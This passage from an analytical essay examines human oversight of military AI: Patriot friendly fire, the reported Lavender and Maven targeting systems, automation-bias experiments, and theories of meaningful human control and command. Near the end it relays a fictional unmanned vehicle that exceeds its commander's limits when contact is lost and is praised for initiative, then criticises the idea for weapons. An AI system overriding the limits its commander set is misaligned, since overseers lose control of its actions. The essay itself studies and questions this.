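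On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says in the public summary of a classified report that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary doesn't describe what the crew that fired on White saw or how long they had, and it says the data are often too poor to establish exact causes.

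The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, roughly one per 20,000 sorties, so a crew could watch the screen for weeks without seeing the software make a serious mistake. Yet two of the eleven targets in this count were friendly aircraft. The crews' trust would have seemed justified on almost any day of the war, but it was most dangerous on the rare occasions when the software identified a target for them to fire at.

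Even without machine learning, an automated system can have categories that are too broad, and its crew can lack the time and information to question it. But the British inquiry could identify the faulty criteria and ask for better ones, which would have been harder with a learned model.

### How Lavender reportedly marked people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) described software that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. The article relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. The Lavender they describe recommends targets and is not an autonomous weapon, since an officer authorises the attack and an aircrew carries it out.

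According to these officers, Lavender's developers used supervised learning to train it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics they shared, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. +972 does not list Lavender's inputs, but it cites a 2021 book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, who recommends a similar program and suggests using signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

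War makes such signs less reliable. People who flee their homes change address and lend or lose their phones. If Lavender relied on these signs and learned them from data collected before the war, the fighting would have made many civilians look more like militants, which is a case of distribution shift. The officers said Lavender marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people who used a militant's old phone. One source who had worked with the development team said the training data labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, marking a rescuer as a militant would have agreed with the training labels.

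The best-known figure, 37,000, is the peak number of people Lavender marked, not the number killed. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said that the total depended on the score required to mark someone, and that officers lowered this threshold on days when they had run out of targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 marked people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. That would be about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a program can classify nearly every civilian correctly and still put thousands of them on a target list.

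The sample of 300 people was large enough for a rough estimate, since chance would move the result by only 3 or 4 percentage points either way. But the estimate would no longer hold once officers lowered the threshold and let in weaker matches. Being affiliated with Hamas is also a looser standard than being a fighter whom soldiers may legally attack.

### What a 20-second check can catch

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, did dozens of these checks a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He mainly listened to a recording or call to make sure that the voice was a man's, since the armed wings have no women.

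Such a check can catch only one kind of mistake. If a fraction $e$ of the recommendations is wrong, and officers reject a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

Suppose the software marks 100 people, 10 of them by mistake, and two of those 10 are women. Checking the voice removes the two women, so $c$ is 0.2. Of the 98 approved targets, 8 are still wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent. If officers looked at the evidence and caught nine of the 10 mistakes, the rate would fall to 1.1 per cent.

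B. said that permission to bomb depended on an assessment of the expected harm to civilians as well as a check of the target's identity. But two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, the assessment would have done little to protect the family of a man marked by mistake. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

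The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a real missile would have arrived soon afterwards. No comparable threat forced an officer to decide within 20 seconds about a man who was at home, often asleep. The army could have allowed more time if it had accepted attacking fewer people. One of the sources defended the quick checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. B. also said that he trusted a statistical procedure more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He is right that grief can distort judgement, but a longer check by someone with no part in the fighting would also have addressed that problem.

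### The Israeli military's denial

In its reply to The Guardian about +972's findings, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed targets. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike.

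The two accounts of how officers checked targets conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF cites what its directives require while the officers describe what they did, and soldiers under pressure can ignore a directive. The accounts do conflict about the software itself. +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His slides showed it rating Palestinians. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's description of a database that only cross-references sources, though the lecture concerned an operation in 2021 and he, like the IDF, insisted that people made the decisions.

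The Israeli military has been more open about another tool, the Gospel. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said the Gospel helped it select many targets quickly and reduce civilian casualties. According to +972, the Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people, so this statement does not contradict the military's later denial. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the competing accounts and finds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

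*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge +972's claims unless the military gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The figures of 37,000 people, 10 per cent and 20 seconds remain claims by a few insiders, and the 20 seconds for each check comes from one of them. The claims are plausible and specific, but other officers may have worked more carefully.

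### Experiments on trust in software

Automation bias would explain much of what B. described, but he may instead have been following an instruction to be quick. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations better than interviews can.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a partly or entirely hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of the ten rounds, an adviser then made a suggestion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training, and whether its suggestion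 was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates their deference because it includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, however good those answers were. If people seldom changed an answer that the adviser shared, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

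It is harder to say whether they were wrong to do so. During practice, they had identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by following an adviser with an unknown record. The 23 per cent also includes switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, so it measures reliance on advice rather than bias.

People also relied on human advisers. They followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more often than a human still in training. If this carries over to war, an officer may defer to a target list for the same reasons whether a program or a colleague compiled it, and software would add to the danger mainly by making the list longer.

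The study's main result was that people with a moderate background in AI deferred to an algorithm most often. Background combined familiarity, experience and knowledge. The researchers estimated that people with the least background switched to the algorithm's answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting, which is a concern for armies that plan short courses on AI. But few participants were near the top of the scale, and the researchers did not assign anyone a background, so people who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways.

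Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for soldiers in this task because relatively junior personnel would do it. That is doubtful for Patriot crews, whose training was one of the causes of the accident. Participants also risked nothing if they waited or chose wrongly. Horowitz and Kahn cite work by Chong and colleagues in which people blamed themselves for mistakes and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. But they also cite work in which users lost trust in a generally reliable system after seeing it fail. A crew that lost too much trust after a friendly-fire accident might hesitate to fire at a real missile.

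Public attitudes are one reason it matters whether approval works in practice. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, in nine countries that were not all the same as those in the earlier research. Support for military AI fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The survey did not test automation bias. But if an approval step reassures the public, a government has a political reason to keep it even if it catches hardly any errors.

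### Targeting at speed in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* cites the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 American strikes by the 32nd day, so O'Connor's total may include Israeli strikes. The American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

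American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that puts satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence about enemy forces on one map. According to Newsmax, it turns a detected threat into a list of options for a commander, taking into account which aircraft and weapons are available. The programme behind it began in 2017 with the narrower purpose of helping analysts find objects in drone footage.

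Maven's contribution to particular strikes is much less certain. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which two unnamed sources said that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and both companies declined to comment. If the sources are right, Maven recommended targets, as Lavender reportedly did, and people decided on the strikes. Nobody has shown publicly how many of the 13,000 targets came from the software, how often it was wrong or how long anyone spent checking.

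The pace alone is not enough to settle this. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work in parallel, and they may have prepared targets long before the war. Spending 20 minutes on each target on the first day's list would have taken 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people, which an army with the resources of the United States could manage.

A claim by Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, implies less care. In remarks quoted by Democracy Now!, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours every day, each target took about five minutes. Sankar sells the system and has reason to make it sound impressive. Others may also have checked the targets afterwards,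 but five minutes is hardly enough to find out who uses a building.

The war's worst known strike on civilians hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably struck the school, killing more than 165 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. People familiar with the findings said the strike used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show that the school had been separated from the neighbouring military site since about 2017 and had bright murals on its walls.

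According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon was still investigating at the end of March whether Maven had played a part. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's opinion is not evidence that software chose the school. If the account of the coordinates is right, the mistake began with an old record, which people could have used without AI. An officer who compared the record with a recent image might well have noticed the school. Faster targeting makes that comparison easier to skip, and software that relies on the same record will repeat its error.

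Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, one of those officials, said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Supporters of these systems hope better information will also spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the AI was introduced, but this does not prove that AI was the cause, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed.

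### Whether approval can be made to work

None of these cases shows that human approval is useless. Its defenders can argue that the Patriot crews had poor displays, poor training and almost no time, and that armies can improve all three. Both inquiries into Patriot took this view. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The British inquiry's finding about delay is the most direct evidence that a slower procedure can prevent a death. However, both inquiries drew their conclusions from accidents, and neither tested whether crews who followed its advice would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft without missing more missiles.

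The Horowitz and Kahn experiment offers some support for training. For each additional aircraft people identified correctly in practice, they switched to the algorithm's answer about 1 percentage point less often, so practice at the task itself may help people keep a sound judgement. Harder rounds, with less time and a better-hidden aircraft, raised switching by 3.5 points. Because time and visibility changed together, the result does not show what effect three extra seconds alone would have.

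Other remedies look weaker. A designer might label a system on the screen as still in testing, so that users treat it with caution. But in the experiment, describing the algorithm as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by less than 2 points. A designer might also require officers to record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants did this, and on the estimate above they still deferred to the algorithm in nearly half of the disagreements. Recording a judgement first may be better than showing the recommendation first, but the experiment did not compare the two.

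Officers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. The Patriot crew would have learned nothing new by looking longer at the same symbol, but they might have learned more through a link to headquarters. When software has marked a person from phone records, an officer would need to see those records, know which of them raised the score, and look for another explanation, such as a change of phone. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly says that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They can know this only if someone has told them where the model tends to fail.

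Checking each target more carefully takes more time, and the total grows with the number of targets. The table shows how long 100 officers, working ten hours a day, would need to check 37,000 people once each.

| Time for each person | Total work | Time for 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | About 12 days |
| 4 hours | 148,000 hours | About 148 days |

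Spending twenty minutes on each person would therefore have been feasible in Gaza within two weeks. Spending four hours on each would have taken five months, though that may be closer to the lengthy process that +972's sources said the army had once used for senior commanders. An army can hire more analysts or mark fewer people, but it can't examine each case thoroughly and keep the speed it bought the software for. The commander of Unit 8200 called people a "bottleneck" in his book, but part of the job of people who approve attacks is to slow down doubtful ones.

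Armies could also measure how well their officers check recommendations. They could mix 200 files on people known to be civilians into a training queue of real recommendations, with no weapon connected to it, and count how many the officers reject. If they reject 180, then $c$ is 0.9, and a list with 10 per cent errors would have about 1 per cent after review. If they reject only 40, the list would still have about 8 per cent, and the army would learn that its approval step barely works before anyone died as a result. The officers should not know that it is a test, because people look harder for mistakes when they expect planted ones.

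## The proposal of meaningful human control

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds because a program recommended it has carried out the human step in the procedure but contributed almost nothing. Such approval lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons.

### Where the phrase came from

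In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" only requires someone to set an area or a type of target before an autonomous weapon starts. But someone always does this, so under that definition every weapon is under human control.

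Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), added that control must amount to more than "pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

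The phrase spread quickly, partly because it left so much open. At a meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) noted that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that they could mean control over a weapon, over functions such as selecting targets, or over something else. UNIDIR thought a precise definition might be unnecessary, since the law forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. But it cited the analyst Paul Scharre's point that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the meeting.

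Human Rights Watch (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The scope of a ban based on this definition would depend on what "meaningful" means. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that the UN's group of experts has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase "meaningful human control" is now also used for driverless cars and medical software, but Liu and Xu (2025) find in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition.

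### The responsibility gap

Another reason philosophers took up the phrase was the worry that nobody might be responsible for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because it sets out how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

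Machine learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

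His vehicle learns during use, as do the office lift and the robot dog in two of his other examples. A drone with a frozen model is a harder case for his argument, because its makers can test the same model that will be deployed. They can't foresee every output, but they can measure how often the model is wrong, so they can less easily claim ignorance.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person had done this, a court would try them for a war crime. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's conclusion that the more autonomous such weapons become, the less anyone can properly blame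 their designers or the officer who ordered their use. Nobody can punish a machine, and although armies could blame the officer anyway, the officer would sometimes have had no control over what the machine did.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing without such responsibility treats the enemy like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

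Sparrow's argument is about machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, and revise them through experience. He does not think that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise new questions. An image classifier on a drone has nothing like beliefs or values, so the argument against today's drones has to rest on their unpredictability alone.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

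The obvious reply is that people answer for the risks they knowingly take. A commander who knows that a type of drone wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in fifty, and sends a group of them over a road with a hundred, should expect two wrongful strikes. Nobody can say beforehand which vehicles the drones will hit, but the commander still chose to launch them. Schieman, discussing Sparrow's argument, grants that in an obvious sense people will bear responsibility for what lethal robots do. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings, though he treats this as a different point.

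Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Hepworth and colleagues say that every weapon's deployment follows from a chain of human decisions, so a chain of responsibility always exists. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

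Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether a person or a machine performed the act. They say autonomy makes it harder, though, to assign responsibility to individuals.

These replies largely defeat the claim that nobody is responsible, but they leave the narrower problem that a wrongful strike can happen even when everyone involved did an adequate job. The contractor who labelled the images may have followed the guidelines, the engineer may have met the error rate in the contract, and the commander may have relied on the test certificate. The chain of command identifies who was in charge at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them knew enough to prevent the death.

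A commander who accepted a 2 per cent risk can explain to a family why the risk seemed worth taking, but not why the drone targeted their car. An artillery officer may be in a similar position after a stray shell. But a shell usually lands near where someone aimed it, whereas a recognition model can send a drone to anything in the search area that resembles a target.

### Tracking and tracing

Theories of meaningful human control are meant to ensure before a launch that someone will be able to answer for the result. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, gave the standard account in 2018, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. A thief who would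 put a stolen watch back on seeing a guard responds to reasons, but someone whose compulsion to steal is so strong that they would take it anyway does not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the idea of meaningful human control into two conditions for machines. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine during a strike.

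The drone in the earlier example searches a marked area for armoured vehicles for forty minutes. Suppose its commander wants to keep an armoured column from reaching a bridge, and to do so lawfully. We can test tracking by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the drone's behaviour changes as the commander's reasons require.

| What changes | What the commander's reasons require | What the drone does |
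|---|---|---|
| A tractor drives through the area | Hold fire | Holds fire if the training images covered such tractors |
| A tank crew climbs out and surrenders | Hold fire | Attacks, because the tank looks the same |
| A bus stops beside a tank | Weigh the harm to the passengers | Attacks, because its labels cover only the tank |
| The column turns back from the bridge | Reconsider the attack | Attacks any tank still in the area |
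| A crew covers its tank with branches | Attack | May miss the tank |

Tracking holds where the reason is visible in the image and the labels capture it. Better training data could help with the tractor and the camouflaged tank. For the surrendering crew or the bus, the designers would have to train the model to recognise people and buses and program the drone to hold fire near them. No image of a tank shows that the bridge is safe, so the drone would need a radio message to learn that the commander's plan had changed.

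Tracing fails in a different way, because no single person has both the understanding and the responsibility. The labelling contractor decided what counts as an armoured vehicle but knows nothing about the mission. The engineer knows that the model performs badly among hedges but not where the drone will fly. The commander knows the area and gave the order, but has read only that the drone finds 90 per cent of armoured vehicles. Tracing would hold if the commander had watched the drone make mistakes in exercises, knew its error rates in similar terrain, and approved the launch knowing that it cannot recognise surrender.

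That commander could rightly be blamed for a strike on a surrendering crew, but the drone would still have failed to respond to a relevant reason. A drone that handled all five changes well but that nobody understood would satisfy tracking without tracing, and its users would have no way to know when it might fail.

The theory leaves it unclear whose reasons count. A drone could faithfully carry out a commander's wish to kill prisoners, so the theory needs a moral or legal standard from elsewhere to define which reasons are "relevant". It also leaves unclear how much the responsible person must understand. No one could meet a requirement to explain why a large network gave a vehicle a score of 0.93, but a trained commander could meet a requirement to know how often the model fails and in what surroundings. This looser requirement is close to Wood and Rebera's view that people can use opaque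 systems responsibly, and it is the only one an army could put into practice soon.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

An army can try to keep control of a weapon by having a person approve each strike or supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, or by limiting in advance what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Each method relies on different assumptions about the learned model.

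Approval appears to assume the least, because a competent person could catch even an unpredictable model's mistakes, but the Patriot and Lavender cases give good reason to doubt that people will do so reliably. Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgement as a finite resource, and an army that asks each officer for dozens of approvals a day will soon exhaust it. Sparrow expected approval to avoid the problem he raised only in the short to medium term, because the pressures that lead armies to adopt military robots also push them to let the robots decide when to fire.

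Supervision requires a more predictable model, since the operator can step in only if mistakes are rare, visible and spread out over time. Suppose one operator watches 20 drones, each drone flags a target every ten minutes on average, and checking a flag takes 15 seconds. The operator then gets a flag every 30 seconds on average. If the flags come at random, the chance that another arrives during a check is

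$$1 - e^{-15/30} \approx 0.39$$

With five drones it falls to about 12 per cent. But when all the drones carry the same model, their mistakes are correlated. Several may flag a convoy of ambulances as a target at once, and the operator will have time to stop only one drone.

Limits set in advance can work without an operator or a radio link, but the commander has to know something about how the model behaves. The expected number of wrongful strikes is roughly

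$$E = p \, d \, A \, T$$

where $p$ is the share of civilian vehicles the model wrongly attacks, $d$ is the number of such vehicles that appear per square kilometre per minute, $A$ is the area and $T$ is the time. Suppose a reusable armed drone searches 4 square kilometres for 40 minutes, with $p$ at 0.02 and $d$ at 0.5. It will encounter 80 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack 1.6 of them on average. If the commander allows only 2 square kilometres and 10 minutes, the average falls to 0.2. But if conditions in this town raise $p$ to 0.10, the averages are 8 and 1.

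The four kinds of limit depend on the model to very different degrees. A limit on target type, such as "attack only armoured vehicles", is only as reliable as the model that recognises the targets. A clock and a navigation system can enforce limits on time and area, which reduce the number of civilians exposed to the model's mistakes. A maximum of two strikes means no more than two wrongful strikes, however badly the model performs, although a single strike on a full bus could still kill many people. A commander who knows little about a model should therefore rely most on a low maximum number of strikes.

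Time limits on weapons date back at least to a 1907 Hague convention, mentioned by UNIDIR, that limits how long unanchored sea mines may stay active. UNIDIR also asks whether armies would reactivate an autonomous weapon whenever its time ran out, and how anyone could verify that a weapon beyond radio range had stopped. Limits on area may not last either, since armies have often used weapons in places the weapons weren't designed for.

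An army can combine these methods, for example by setting tight limits on area and time and requiring approval near houses. Article 36 would still ask whether this gave the army control over individual attacks. A forty-minute search for one column could plausibly count as a single attack, while a week of searching a whole province could not. Article 36's 2013 paper doesn't set a boundary between the two.

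### Giving control a score

A reviewer who has to decide whether a system is under enough control might like a number. Nayak and colleagues offer one. They devised it for autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose and attack targets on computer networks, but their five criteria would fit a drone equally well. Each gets a score from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the system ($U$), whether it can predict the targets ($P$), whether it can override the system ($O$), how much time there is to intervene ($T$), and whether outsiders can audit the record afterwards ($A$). The total is

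$$C = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

A system complies if its total exceeds a threshold that rises with the probability π that its most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian:

$$C^{*} = 0.70\,\pi + 0.30\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Nayak and colleagues set it at 15, which gives a threshold of 0.875 when π is 0.85. Eleven past cyber operations attributed to states scored between 0.19 and 0.66. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, scored 0.44. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91 and passed.

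The weights have little basis. Override gets the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and the ICRC both stress the ability to stop a system, and earlier research found that people value oversight and predictability in autonomous weapons. These sources support including the criteria but do not show that override should get 0.30 rather than 0.20 or 0.50. Nayak and colleagues say that the weights are illustrative. They designed an expert survey that could supply better ones but did not carry it out. They also note that no court has adopted an $R$ of 15.

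The imaginary system would rank above the eleven real ones under any weights, because it scores higher on every criterion. The weights matter when a system is near the threshold. A system that scores 0.60 for override and perfectly on everything else gets a total of 0.88 and passes, although the threshold calculation assumes an override score of about 0.93. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this and require a separate check of each criterion. That check is more useful than the total, since it would stop good record-keeping from making up for the inability to switch a weapon off.

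The threshold rises to 0.98 for a purely civilian target such as a hospital. But attacking such a target is illegal no matter how well people control the weapon, so no score should pass.

Nayak and colleagues also had three instances of a large language model score all the cases from short descriptions. The scores agreed closely, but the imaginary system, the only example of compliance, received just 0.80 to 0.82 and so failed. Their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are clear, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

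### Machines that obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who hesitates may die, so frightened soldiers shoot at people who turn out to be unarmed. A machine has no life to protect and can wait until someone fires at it. It does not take revenge for a dead friend or ignore evidence because it expected an enemy. It could also combine information from several sensors faster than a person, and record abuses by the soldiers around it.

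If Arkin is right that machines would kill fewer civilians, an army that keeps soldiers in charge has to justify the additional deaths. It is hard to see how telling the families that a person made the decision could do so. Anyone who values human control has to accept the additional deaths or show that human control would not cause them.

Nobody has shown publicly that a machine can achieve this in realistic conditions. Article 36 also raised a legal objection in 2013. Proportionality has no fixed point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers disagree about which factors to count, so a commander has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 adds that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to, and a machine would not be making that choice even if it always produced the right result.

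This objection matters less if a commander, instead of the machine, judges proportionality and then sends a machine that holds fire until someone attacks it. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest against requiring approval of each strike, and it is compatible with limits set in advance. His comparison also depends on who sets the machine's threshold for firing. Although a machine feels no fear, a frightened or vengeful commander can lower the threshold for a whole fleet.

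### Whether accuracy is enough

The dignity argument would apply even if Arkin's machine made no mistakes. Its defenders say that killing is so serious that a person must consider the individual target and decide whether to kill them. In their view, a machine that attacks whatever matches a profile treats a soldier as an object to be sorted. *Robots and respect* builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that the rules of war depend on respecting the enemy as a person as well as on limiting deaths. If so, the way someone kills an enemy soldier could wrong him even if the law allows the killing.

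Armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench usually can't see the men in it, and few people think the shell violates their dignity in some special way. *Robots and respect* concedes that the strongest version of the argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a commander's tool for killing, the argument is much weaker. Wood and Rebera think machines only carry out processes and do not decide or act. That seems right for a drone with a frozen image classifier, which has no aims of its own.

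A more modest version of the dignity argument still holds, because it concerns the commander's attitude. Sparrow says that nobody takes responsibility for who is killed by anti-personnel mines, and that using them implies this doesn't matter. The same criticism applies to a commander who launches a drone to kill any person who resembles a fighter. It applies less to a drone that attacks only radars or empty vehicles, so the dignity argument is a better reason to forbid autonomous attacks on people than to forbid all autonomous weapons.

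### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". This is modelled on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to choose the means. They argue that direct control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and requires radio links that an enemy will attack. Armies already give human subordinates authority over life and death without supervising every action, and still hold commanders responsible.

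They credit the term to S. Kate Devitt, who used it in 2023 for a somewhat different idea. Devitt proposed written directives that authorise well-defined actions in foreseeable situations, much as a patient can record which treatments they want if they become unable to speak.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision once contact returns, and Hepworth and colleagues present it as good initiative.

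The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander tells a drone to destroy a tank inside a marked area, and the tank drives 300 metres past the boundary into a village. The drone has lost contact with the commander. If it is allowed to exceed its limits to serve the commander's main aim, it can follow the tank and attack it among the houses. The commander may have drawn the boundary to keep the drone out of the village, and approval after the strike would come too late.

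*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the idea of command. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says that losing control of a detail need not mean losing control of what matters more. A commander can therefore leave the route to a machine. But "destroy the tank without harming the village" is one goal, and if the drone achieves only half of it, the commander is not in control at any level.

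The comparison with human subordinates also fails after a mistake. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain the decision and face a court, but a drone can do neither. The commander must therefore answer for what its software did against the order, which is the unfairness Sparrow described. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between a commander and a machine is impossible, and rely instead on testing, training and one-way confidence.

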